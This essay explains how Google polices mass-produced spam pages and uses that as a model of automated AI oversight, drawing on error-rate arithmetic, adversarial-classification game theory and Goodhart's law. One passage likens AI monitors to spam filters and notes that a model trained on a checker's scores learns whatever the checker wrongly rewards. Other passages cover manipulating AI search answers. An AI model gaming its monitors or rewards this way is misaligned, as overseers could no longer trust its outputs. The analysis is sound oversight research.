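# Search engine countermeasures against scaled content abuse as a model of automated oversight

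## How search engines police pages and why this resembles AI oversight

Search engines such as Google use rules, automated filters and penalties to keep mass-produced, low-value pages out of their results. Since March 2024, Google has used the term "scaled content abuse" for producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Automated filters do nearly all of the checking, and people review the rest. This makes web search a large and long-running case of automated oversight, the use of automated systems to check the output of other automated systems. AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to check another's work.

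### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google's search engine works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. No central register of web pages exists, so in the crawling stage a program named Googlebot downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Site owners can also submit lists of their pages. During indexing, Google's systems analyse the text and images of each page, group pages with similar content and pick one page from each group to represent it. They store this information in the index, the database from which Google answers searches. When someone types a query, the systems find matching pages in the index and rank them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, and Google does not accept payment to rank a page higher.

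Pages drop out at every stage. Googlebot skips some addresses it knows about, and Google doesn't guarantee any page a place in the index, even one that follows all the rules. It lists low quality as a common reason for leaving a page out. Google says the index still holds hundreds of billions of web pages and other items, far too many for any human staff to read.

### What a high rank is worth

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means designing pages so that search engines rank them higher. Much of it is harmless, such as using clear headings and making pages load quickly, and it helps good pages as well as bad ones. The SEO industry was worth $76 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

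A high ranking is worth money because clicks concentrate on the top results. In 2017 the European Commission reported, in a competition case against Google, that the top result on a desktop computer received about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results, and that the ten results on the first page together received about 95%. The first result on the second page received about 1%. The Commission argued that relevance alone could not explain so steep a drop.

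A site owner can turn those clicks into income by showing adverts, by selling something, or by placing affiliate links, which send the reader to a shop and earn the site a commission. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that affiliate marketing suits search because it depends on the reader's trust in whoever recommends the product. People already trust their search engine, and some of that trust carries over to pages near the top of the results, so a page's owner may do better by improving its rank than by testing the products. The researchers followed 7,392 queries like "best headphones" for a year on Google (through a privacy service, Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo. Only a small portion of product reviews on the web carried affiliate links, yet most of the results did. Sites that earn commissions have more reason to pay for optimisation, which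 would produce this pattern even if the ranking systems did not favour affiliate links.

Adverts reward volume even more directly. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites written mostly by language models, found 18 sites whose advertising income went to a single account. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of one fictitious author with a generated portrait. Together they held over 290,000 posts. Sites of this kind were less likely than others to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners make money from single visits and care little whether visitors return.

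A high search ranking seems to bring a page fewer visitors than it used to. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) reports that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60% in 2024. One cause is AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary results. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* estimates that the top-ranked page loses 58% of its clicks. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Google maintains that the total volume of clicks is holding up. As Search Engine Journal points out, that could be true if people search more often while clicking less per search, but Google has released no data to settle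 it. SparkToro's comparison is also weakened because its figures for 2024 and 2026 come from different panels of users. If the decline is real, it probably hurts careful publishers more than mass producers, who have almost no costs to recover on each page.

### Search spam and its scale

Google defines search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Its list includes keyword stuffing (repeating search terms unnaturally), cloaking (showing the search engine a different page from the one visitors see), buying links, and planting pages on hacked sites. The list also includes scaled content abuse, which Google judges by the pages' purpose and value to readers, regardless of the tool that produced them. By November 2026, the definition of spam also covered attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search.

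The usual measure of the problem is that Google finds 40 billion spammy pages every day. This figure comes from Google (2021), the company's report on its work against spam in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how language models affected the volume of spam. Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report* compares it with the 25 billion a day that Google gave for 2019. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* now gives the 40 billion in the present tense without a year, though an earlier version of the page included the words "In 2020 alone". Google also did not explain how it counted the pages. Ten days at that rate would yield 400 billion pages, on the order of the entire index, so the count may well include many pages that the crawler encounters repeatedly.

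In the same report, Google estimated that its automated systems kept more than 99% of visits from Search free of spam. Because this figure measures visits rather than pages, there could still be a great deal of spam on pages that few people reach. The estimate also relies on Google's own judgement of what is spam, so it can easily leave out spam that Google fails to recognise.

### What language models changed

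Before language models, mass production left detectable signs in the text. A spammer could copy other people's pages, which could be caught by comparing them with the originals, or have a program assemble new ones, which usually came out as nonsense. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes a late example, which an AI agent found while looking for faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text. It was a content farm on Google's free hosting service, which accounted for 1.4 million documents, about 5% of the collection's Slovak text. The pages consisted of scraped fragments of financial glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers, and some switched into Czech or Slovenian halfway down. A check for near-duplicates missed them entirely because hardly any two were alike, though a Slovak reader would have recognized them as spam within a few lines.

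A language model removes that second giveaway as well, because its text reads like ordinary prose and is new each time, so there is no original to match. It also needs very little instruction. He and Govindan note that a commercial website builder can produce a whole blog from a title and a one-sentence summary of each post. For their tests, they had language models write 1,172 sites of about 15 pages each on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page. A human writer cannot match that price, and paying a human reviewer to spend a few minutes on a page now costs far more than producing it.

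DT Next's *Google detects 25 billion spammy pages daily in Search* (2020) quotes Google's explanation that a low-quality page may contain all the right words for a query, so language systems cannot recognise it from content alone, and the signs of low quality are in the behaviour around the page. Fluent machine-generated text makes search engines rely more on that behaviour.

Spammers now also target AI answers, which a language model composes from pages it retrieves. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping web content so that these answers cite or repeat it. *GEOHunter* (2026), an investigation of one GEO network, contrasts GEO with raising a page's search rank, which typically involves running or hacking websites and building links to them. For GEO, an article only has to be among the pages the system retrieves, and its producer can post it on an established platform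 that the system already treats as reliable.

### The five parts of an oversight system

Any process for checking more material than people can read needs a rule, a detector, a source of ground truth, a sanction and an appeal. In search, the rule is Google's published spam policy. The detector is a set of automated systems, including the machine-learning system SpamBrain. These systems keep some pages out of the index during crawling, then check for spam again among the pages that match a query before Google shows the results.

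Ground truth means an independent way of knowing whether the detector was right. Google has the verdicts of its spam removal team, reports from users, and the scores of paid quality raters, who judge how well the ranking systems perform, but any of these can be wrong. When Bevendorff and Wiegmann separately sorted the leading review sites into categories such as magazine, content farm and spam, they agreed on about three quarters of them, and several of their disagreements were over whether a site was a content farm or spam. Lacking a reliable list of machine-written sites to test against, He and Govindan built their own test set. They took the human-written pages from 2014 archives, before modern language models were in common use, and generated the machine-written sites themselves.

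Search engines penalize offending pages by ranking them lower or removing them from the results. Where the automated systems fall short, a human reviewer can impose a penalty called a manual action. Google tries to notify the owner, who can fix the fault and appeal by requesting reconsideration. In the European Economic Area, Google has added a faster procedure, with fuller reasons, for disputes over its site reputation policy, which covers third-party content that exploits an established site's reputation.

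Search engine policing resembles AI oversight because in both, a filter that cannot examine everything closely judges the output of a generator that gains by passing it. A spammer earns money from each page that gets through, and so keeps using whatever methods work. When developers train an AI system on an automated checker's scores, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that the checker wrongly rates as good. The five parts also have counterparts in AI oversight. The developer's specification is the rule, a monitoring model is the detector, a sample of human-reviewed cases is the ground truth, blocking or retraining is the sanction, and people who think the monitor has blocked good work need a way to appeal. A spammer sets out to deceive, while a model in training may have no such aim, but both put the same kind of pressure on the filter.

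### Error rates and the base rate

A filter can fail in two directions. Its false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of unacceptable items that it misses. Neither tells a site owner how likely a given flag is to be wrong. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact unacceptable. With base rate *b*, false positive rate *p* and false negative rate *n*, the share of flags that are wrong is

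p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − n)b]

An example from He and Govindan can be worked through in whole numbers. Of 10,000 websites, 500 (5%) are machine-written, and the aim is to flag exactly those. A detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500. Even if it catches all 500 machine-written sites, about one in six of its 595 flags is a mistake. If the base rate falls to 0.5%, the same detector catches 50 machine-written sites and wrongly flags about 100 others, so two in three of its flags are mistakes.

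Real detectors also miss things, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms generally has to accept more misses. He and Govindan cite a benchmark on which lowering the false positive rate of Binoculars, an open-source detector of machine-written text, from 5% to 1% raised its false negative rate from 20% to 27%. At the second pair of rates, the detector in the example with 500 machine-written sites catches 365, misses 135 and still wrongly flags 95. The misses harm readers, and the false alarms harm honest site owners. Even a tiny false positive rate matters at the size of the web. A rate of one in a thousand across a hundred billion acceptable pages would produce a hundred million wrong flags.

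### Why the evidence is partial

Google does not publish the error rates of its filters or the signals they use. It traces this caution to 1999, when its founders published a paper on PageRank, which ranks pages by the links that point to them, and spammers began paying each other for links.

Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, argued for secrecy in an affidavit to a US court in January 2026. The court had found that Google held an unlawful monopoly in search and had ordered it to share data with competitors, including a spam score for each page in its index. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", Reid wrote in the affidavit, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reproduces in part. Spammers often buy or hack respectable sites and replace the content, and they could use leaked scores to find pages Google considers low-risk.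 The order would cost Google money, which gave Reid a reason to oppose it, but her statement agrees with what the company had said for years outside court. The dispute is still open, and both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Outsiders have only partial evidence of how Google's filters work. They can read the rules but not the thresholds at which a filter acts. A site owner can see that traffic collapsed in the week of an update, but not which signal caused it. Researchers can test the detectors they have, which may differ considerably from Google's, and count the machine-written sites that appear in search results. But they have no list of the pages that the filters removed before anyone searched.

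## Theory of a filter facing a cheaper, adaptive generator

Outsiders don't have Google's error rates, so they can't measure how well its filters work on machine-written pages. But they can use arithmetic and game theory to work out what happens to a filter when the generator it faces becomes cheaper and starts to adapt.

### Volume and base rates

Suppose V abusive pages arrive in a month and the filter catches a share t of them, so that V(1 − t) survive. With a million abusive pages and a filter that catches 99%, 10,000 survive. If the volume rises to 10 million and the filter does not improve, 100,000 survive. To get back to 10,000, the filter has to catch 99.9%, so its miss rate must fall from 1% to 0.1%. Any tenfold rise in volume requires a tenfold cut in the miss rate to keep the number of surviving pages constant. Going from 99% to 99.9% means catching nine in ten of the pages that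 used to get through, and those are probably the hardest to catch.

More abuse also makes the filter's flags more reliable. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is one minus the share of wrong flags worked out earlier. With b again for the base rate and p for the false positive rate:

precision = tb / [tb + p(1 − b)]

A higher base rate therefore raises precision even if the filter does not change. The table shows this for a filter that catches 99% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of 10 million acceptable pages.

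| | 1 million abusive pages | 10 million abusive pages |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Abusive pages flagged | 990,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Acceptable pages flagged | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 99% |
| Abusive pages missed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive share of the pages that pass | 0.1% | 1% |

An operator who judged this filter by its precision would see it improve even as the abuse that got past it grew tenfold. Counts of spam removed are similarly flawed because they rise with the volume of spam even if the filter doesn't improve.

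### A spammer who adapts

These formulas treat the error rates as fixed, but a spammer who sees pages fail can change the next batch. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between an email filter and a spammer. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer, who knows the weights, looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The filter then adapts by working out, for each message that looks innocent, which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as that message. It includes their probability when estimating how likely the message is to be spam.

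The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message but not remove any. The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The adapted filter missed 93, and false positives fell from two to none because spam now rarely arrived undisguised, so a message that looked like ordinary spam was more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 spam messages and the adapted one missed 164.

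The recovery assumed that the filter had access to the spammer's costs, payoffs and method. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though they expected that each side could make a rough guess. They also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to associate them with spam, the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, so a measurement from a single round could have shown either one.

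### Cheap signals and costly ones

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a designer who expects gaming from the start. The designer first publishes a filter, and everyone it will judge, honest or not, can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person will bear any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The effect is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose that spammers score 0 on it, honest people score 3, each extra point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 2 to everyone. Spammers will buy fewer than two points, so a bar at 2.5 keeps them all out and admits all the honest people. If the price of a point falls to 0.1, a spammer can clear that bar for 0.25. To keep spammers out, the designer has to raise the bar to 20, where faking would cost the full 2. Honest people must then buy 17 points for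 1.70, which uses up most of what they gain from acceptance. Now suppose that a new tool halves the price for spammers only. They can afford almost 40 points, while honest people can reach no higher than 23. The feature is then useless, because any bar that stops the spammers also stops honest people.

The two costs come from an experiment in the same paper on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Hardt and colleagues set the cost of a one-standard-deviation increase at 0.1 for word count and 1 for followers, numbers they admitted were rather arbitrary. For features such as phone numbers and web links, the cost was mainly lost business, because an advert without contact details sells little. They then simulated spammers who responded to each filter, and their filter beat a standard one even when the gaming was mild and the assumed costs were somewhat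 wrong. Because no real spammers took part, the test supports the method more than it supports any particular list of costly signals.

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce long, fluent web pages that cover a subject. They have had less effect on the cost of getting links from independent sites or building a long record with readers. The theory predicts that search engines will give less weight to the text qualities and more to links and track record, and that spammers will respond by buying these ready-made, for instance by taking over an old, respected site.

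Hardt and colleagues also doubt the value of secrecy, which Google relies on, because information about a filter can leak and outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. But they allow that the analysis may show secrecy to be necessary for some problems.

Even a designer who knows all the costs may be unable to find the best filter. When the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends up, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal filter. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal filter is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to local optima, which are filters that no small change would improve. A search engine that keeps patching its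 filters may therefore be doing about as well as anyone could.

Penalties can keep a signal informative even when it is easy to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the model. Faking stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by what the faker stands to lose, at least equals the advantage of faking over the best honest alternative. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking has an advantage of 0.4. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught carries a further penalty of 1, so the faker stands to lose 2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 plus an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

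The break-even point in this example is a 20% chance of detection. A spammer with a disposable site loses only the value of the acceptance when caught. That is half as much, so the break-even point doubles to 40%. Penalties on whole sites should therefore deter an established publisher much more than someone who can register a new address the next day.

Auditing also leads to false accusations, so more of it is not always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, overall welfare is highest when auditing is just strong enough to stop the faking. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. A search engine is somewhere between the two, since it loses a little when a good site disappears from its results, while the site's owner may lose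 a business.

### Competition between publishers

Ranking can damage the web even when nobody breaks a rule. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models publishers who choose what to write about and earn money only when their page ranks first. Suppose that two-thirds of searches concern one topic and a third concern another, and that two publishers can each cover one topic. If both pick the popular topic, each ranks first for half of its searches, or a third of the total. Switching to the other topic would also bring in a third, so neither has a reason to move, and a third of searchers find nothing. If the publishers split up, everyone would find a page, which is 1.5 times as many searchers. The paper proves that no ranking rule can guarantee a smaller gap for every mix of searches.

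*Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes a similar loss within a single page. The page covers a common topic and a rare one that no other page mentions. If it ranks poorly for the common topic, its publisher may delete the rare material to make the page look more focused, and the web loses that information. The usual practice of ranking pages by their probability of relevance encourages this. A search engine that sometimes swaps two similarly relevant pages, so that the broader one ranks first, can serve its users better in the long run.

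Kurland and Tennenholtz also report, from theory and from small competitions between students, that publishers copy pages that already rank highly. The ranking function is secret, so the top results are the best evidence of what it rewards. Secrecy can thus spread the faults of whichever page ranks first, including false claims. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, analyse publishers who also want to stay close to the document they first wrote, which limits how much they will change it to rank higher. That limit doesn't apply to someone who has a language model write thousands of pages from scratch, because they have no original document to preserve.

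A spam filter helps little here because each page may be acceptable by itself. The harm comes from the whole collection, and only a change to the ranking system would remove the incentive.

### Goodhart's law

Much of this is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Search engines can't observe quality directly, so they rank pages by measurable signs of it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

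The regressional variant occurs even when no one cheats. A score is true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If quality and error both follow bell curves of equal width, pages that score four points above the mean are, on average, only two points above it in quality. A search engine can allow for this by discounting high scores, but discounting does not identify which of the top pages were lucky.

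In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among typical articles, the longer ones may well be more thorough, but that is weak evidence that a 20,000-word answer to a simple question is thorough. The training data of a ranking system built on ordinary pages contains few such cases, and language models make them easy to produce.

The causal variant arises when the person using the measure changes the situation it describes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, after which scores on two tests no longer correlate as they used to. Similarly, if careful publishers tend to have fast websites and a search engine speeds up every site by serving stored copies, speed no longer indicates a careful publisher.

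In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own purposes, as when website owners began buying links because PageRank counted them. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this variant the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A search engine that ranks recently updated pages higher would similarly encourage owners to change the date and little else. Scaled content abuse is mainly adversarial, but it makes the other variants worse. A producer who publishes a hundred thousand pages has many more chances of having one ranked too high by mistake, and will find some of the unusual cases in which the ranking system fails.

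*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one is not what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically correct. Distinguishing the two categories is still useful to a search engine, because a statistical correction can deal with random error but not with a spammer who studies the correction.

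The amount of harm depends on how large the measure's rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form occurs. For search, this suggests that a score with many small errors is safer than one that is usually accurate but occasionally rates a worthless page far above everything else. Spammers will look for those large errors and exploit them repeatedly. A measure can also decay gradually. When Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated repeated rewriting towards a fixed ranker, the features the ranker rewarded became a weaker guide to quality in all six subject areas.

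### Who gains from cheaper models

Cheaper language models help both sides, but not equally. The generator has to pay for the pages the filter catches as well as those that get through. If a page costs k to make, has a chance t of being caught and earns m if it gets through, mass production is profitable when (1 − t)m > k. He and Govindan paid roughly two cents a page for their test sites. At that price, a hundred pages cost $2, and if the filter catches 99%, the one page that survives on average has to earn more than $2. If a human writer charged $20 a page, it would have to earn more than $2,000.

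The same condition determines how low a filter's miss rate must be to make abuse unprofitable. If a page costs two cents to produce and earns $10 if it survives, the miss rate must be below 0.2%. If the production cost falls by a factor of ten, the miss rate must be below 0.02%. Cheaper checking does not by itself lower the miss rate. Reading a page more closely helps only if the page contains evidence of abuse, and the text alone may not provide it, since detectors for machine-written prose have limits.

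The filter also has to check acceptable pages. In the earlier table it examines 11 million pages to find the first million abusive ones. A single pass over 100 billion items, only part of Google's index, would cost $2 billion at two cents each, but $10 million at a hundredth of a cent, which Google could easily afford. Checking therefore has to be far cheaper than writing, and an operator can achieve this by running crude tests on everything and expensive ones only on suspicious cases. Dalvi and colleagues included the cost of measuring each feature in their model, but email features cost almost nothing to measure, so their experiments didn't test that part.

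A spammer needs only some pages to pass the filter. If each page independently has a 1% chance of passing, a spammer who submits 100 pages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who submits 300 has a 95% chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because a page that gets through often reveals a weakness that the spammer can exploit with a thousand similar pages. The filter's catch rate then falls for all of them.

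But similarity also helps the filter. The filter can remove every page on a site with one decision, and it can remove many sites together if it has evidence that they share an owner. The cost per page then matters much less. To avoid losing sites together, a spammer must make them look unrelated, which takes separate addresses, accounts and histories. These have not become cheaper nearly as fast as text has. The cost argument therefore applies most strongly to a filter that judges pages one at a time.

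### Where search departs from the theory

Most of these models assume that gaming leaves a page's true quality unchanged. Hardt and colleagues judge their filter against each person's original features, so someone who improves in order to pass still counts as unacceptable. But website owners can respond to a stricter filter by testing the products they review or hiring an expert, which is what Google wants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti separate real improvement from faking, but they have to specify in advance which changes count as which. That may be hard to do for a page that a language model has expanded and a person has partly checked.

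The models also assume that the players know more than real ones do. A spammer cannot see Google's thresholds and must infer them from pages that rise or vanish, often weeks later and for unclear reasons, which slows adaptation. Google does not know the spammers' costs, and its training examples may include unrecognised abuse, whereas Dalvi and colleagues assume a training set that the spammer has not touched. Hardt's designer commits to one filter and the publishers' game keeps its ranking rule fixed, but Google changes its systems all the time, which can make an expensive workaround worthless before it has earned back its cost.

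Ben Basat and colleagues assume that a publisher earns more when it serves the reader better, and they leave other cases for later work. Scaled content abuse is one of those cases, because the publisher earns money from a page full of adverts even if the reader leaves disappointed.

Finally, the games between filter and spammer end with a page being accepted or rejected, and the volume formula counts every page that passes the filter equally, but search engines also rank pages. For a popular query, a hundred thousand spam pages that pass the filter compete with one another and with established sites for ten places on the first page, and most will never get a visitor, so the formula exaggerates the harm to readers. It is more accurate for obscure queries, where there may be fewer than ten good pages and a spam page can reach the top because nobody else has written about the subject.

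## How Google's written rules moved from automation to purpose

The models so far assume that someone can say which pages are unacceptable. Google's rule for mass-produced pages used to depend on whether a program had generated the text, but it now depends on why the owner published so many pages and whether they help anyone.

### The ban on automatically generated content

Until April 2022, the summary of Google's guidelines for site owners listed "Automatically generated content" as forbidden, without qualification. Google qualified this on a longer page, reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content*, where it reserved the right to act against content meant to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The page's examples were mostly techniques, such as swapping words for synonyms, stitching together passages from other sites, and generating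 text with Markov chains, simple statistical models that choose each word from the few before it. Machine translation counted only if nobody had reviewed it before publication.

In early April 2022, someone asked John Mueller, a search analyst at Google, how the company treated sites with AI-written text. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Mueller replied that such text was "still automatically generated content" and so against the guidelines. He would not say definitively whether Google could tell it from human writing.

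Within two weeks, Google added "intended to manipulate search rankings" to the entry in the summary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines When Intended To Manipulate* (2022) points out that the longer page had contained this limit for a couple of years, so the edit made the summary match the full text and did not really relax the rule. Mueller's answer fitted the old summary better than the full text. Search Engine Land recounts that in 2019 Mueller suggested Google might become more open to machine-written pages once it could no longer tell them from human ones.

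### Google accepts AI-written pages

Ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Google (2023) told site owners that "appropriate use of AI or automation is not against our guidelines", though using either one mainly to manipulate rankings remained a violation. The company argued that about ten years earlier, when people worried about articles mass-produced by human writers, nobody thought it should ban human writing, and it improved its ranking systems instead. It added that automation had long produced useful pages, such as weather forecasts, sports scores and transcripts.

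The precedent supports judging pages by quality, but it leaves out cost, since human writers were never as cheap as a language model.

By early 2024, the old rule covered only "spammy" automatically generated content. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) records its last wording, which defined a violation as content that a program generated, that added nothing original or of sufficient value, and whose main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

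### The rule on scaled content abuse

On 5 March 2024, Google removed the automation requirement from its rule. Scaled content abuse now means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether people, software or both produce them. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content came purely from automation. Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management at Google, projected that the new policies and accompanying ranking changes would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%.

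| Version of the rule | Needs automation | Needs an aim of manipulating rankings | Needs many pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary list before April 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Longer page, April 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last version before March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaled content abuse, since March 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |

Google gives five examples and adds that there are others:

- producing many pages with generative AI or similar tools without adding value for users
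- scraping feeds, search results or other material to fill many pages, even if software then translates or rewords it
- combining content from different pages without adding value
- creating several sites to hide how much content there is
- publishing many pages that contain search keywords but make little or no sense to a reader

The second, third and fifth adapt examples from the old rule. Google removed the mention of Markov chains. It also dropped the special condition about reviewing translations, because it now judges a translation by its value to readers. In June 2025, Google deleted its advice that site owners block its crawler from all automatically translated pages. Google's *Latest documentation updates* gives the March 2024 policy as the reason.

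Rijo notes that Google has never disclosed a page count, publishing rate or ratio that would trigger the rule. Volume alone is not a violation.

The announcement also leaves some doubt about what counts as a violation. In the definition, Google combines a manipulative purpose with a failure to help users. In the questions and answers, Google calls producing content at scale abusive if the purpose is to manipulate rankings, and does not mention whether the content helps users. An owner who cares only about rankings but publishes pages that readers find useful would break the second version but probably not the first. The 2023 guidance supports the first version, since Google wrote there that useful, original content might do well however it was produced.

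### Two rules against borrowed trust

Google announced two other policies on the same day, both about pages that profit from a reputation somebody else earned. Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of its domain, so it doesn't have to assess every new page from scratch. But this presumption also gives spammers a reason to buy or rent space on a respected site, as the theory of costly signals predicts.

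Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and filling it with content of little value, mainly to exploit the address's past reputation. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site. Google says that nobody does this by accident and that such sites are generally meant to be found only through search engines. It allows people to reuse an old address for an original site. This is probably the easiest of the three policies to apply, because an investigator can compare the address's recorded history with its present use.

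Site reputation abuse has been harder to define. It occurs when a site hosts an outside party's content mainly because the site already ranks well, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site. In March 2024, the test was whether the host closely oversaw the content, so a publisher could keep renting out pages as long as it supervised them. Google closed this loophole in November 2024 by applying the policy regardless of the host's involvement. By March 2025, its examples of abuse included an established site that branched into a new area, mainly with freelance work, because the content would rank better on that site.

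Oversight returned to the policy in August 2026, when Google revised it after discussions with the European Commission. The revision, explained in Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), also exempted search results in the European Economic Area from the company's manual actions. Human reviewers now consider whether the host contributed enough to make the content part of its own site. They look at design, quality, stated authorship and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere, and Google states that no single factor is necessary or sufficient. In one of Google's examples, a news site opens a cooking section, with affiliate links, written by a freelancer who interviews chefs. Google says it would be unlikely to act, because the interviews are original and the news site takes clear editorial responsibility.

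In 2025, a publisher with such a section could easily have thought it was forbidden. The older example depended on the publisher's motive, which outsiders can't see, while the newer one describes things a reviewer can check.

### Rater guidelines and AI answers

Google also revised the instructions for its quality raters. The March 2024 edition mentioned AI-written text only once, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The mention concerned an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk, on a site that admitted in its terms that "some articles" came from AI and might contain errors. Readers could not tell which ones, so the page deserved the Lowest rating.

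The January 2025 edition mentioned generative AI 14 times, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Most mentions were warnings, but one described it as a helpful tool that people can misuse. Search Engine Land (2025) describes Google's target as content with little or no effort, originality or value, so the article overstates the change when it summarises it as an instruction to give AI-generated content the Lowest score. Section 4.6.5, on scaled content abuse, is closer to the policy of March 2024. Under the September 2025 version of that section, according to Rijo, raters should examine several pages of a site and rate mass-produced, valueless content Lowest even if they can't tell how the owner made it.

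On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. A Google text from March 2025 had defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate search systems "in order to rank highly". The new definition covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google called this a clarification, but it closed a gap in the wording, because a page can influence an AI answer without ranking highly. A BBC journalist had already got Google's AI search tools to name him the winner of the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

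On the same day, Google published a guide to appearing in AI answers. When someone asks a question, Google's model may also run several related searches, a step called query fan-out, and a site owner might write a separate page for each search. In the guide, Google says that doing this mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses breaks its scaled content policy. Google is milder about inauthentic mentions of a product around the web, which it calls less helpful than they might seem. It therefore encourages owners to seek a place in AI answers but forbids them to manipulate those answers, and the difference again depends largely on purpose.

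### The instruction to check facts by hand

On 1 October 2026, Google added three sentences to its guidance on AI-written content (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*). In the first two, Google explains that language models predict likely words and do not retrieve facts, so their output may contain errors. In the third, it calls it "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing. Google also reworded a sentence to extend the review to page titles, image descriptions and other data that can appear in search results.

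Google announced no change to its rankings. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said it edited the page to match presentations at its developer events. Lily Ray, a search consultant, nevertheless took the edit as the strongest of several signs that a major update was near. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Ray's firm has a commercial interest, since such consultancies sell help to penalised sites. Google had also released four spam updates in 2026 by then, so another one soon would not show that the edit had signalled it.

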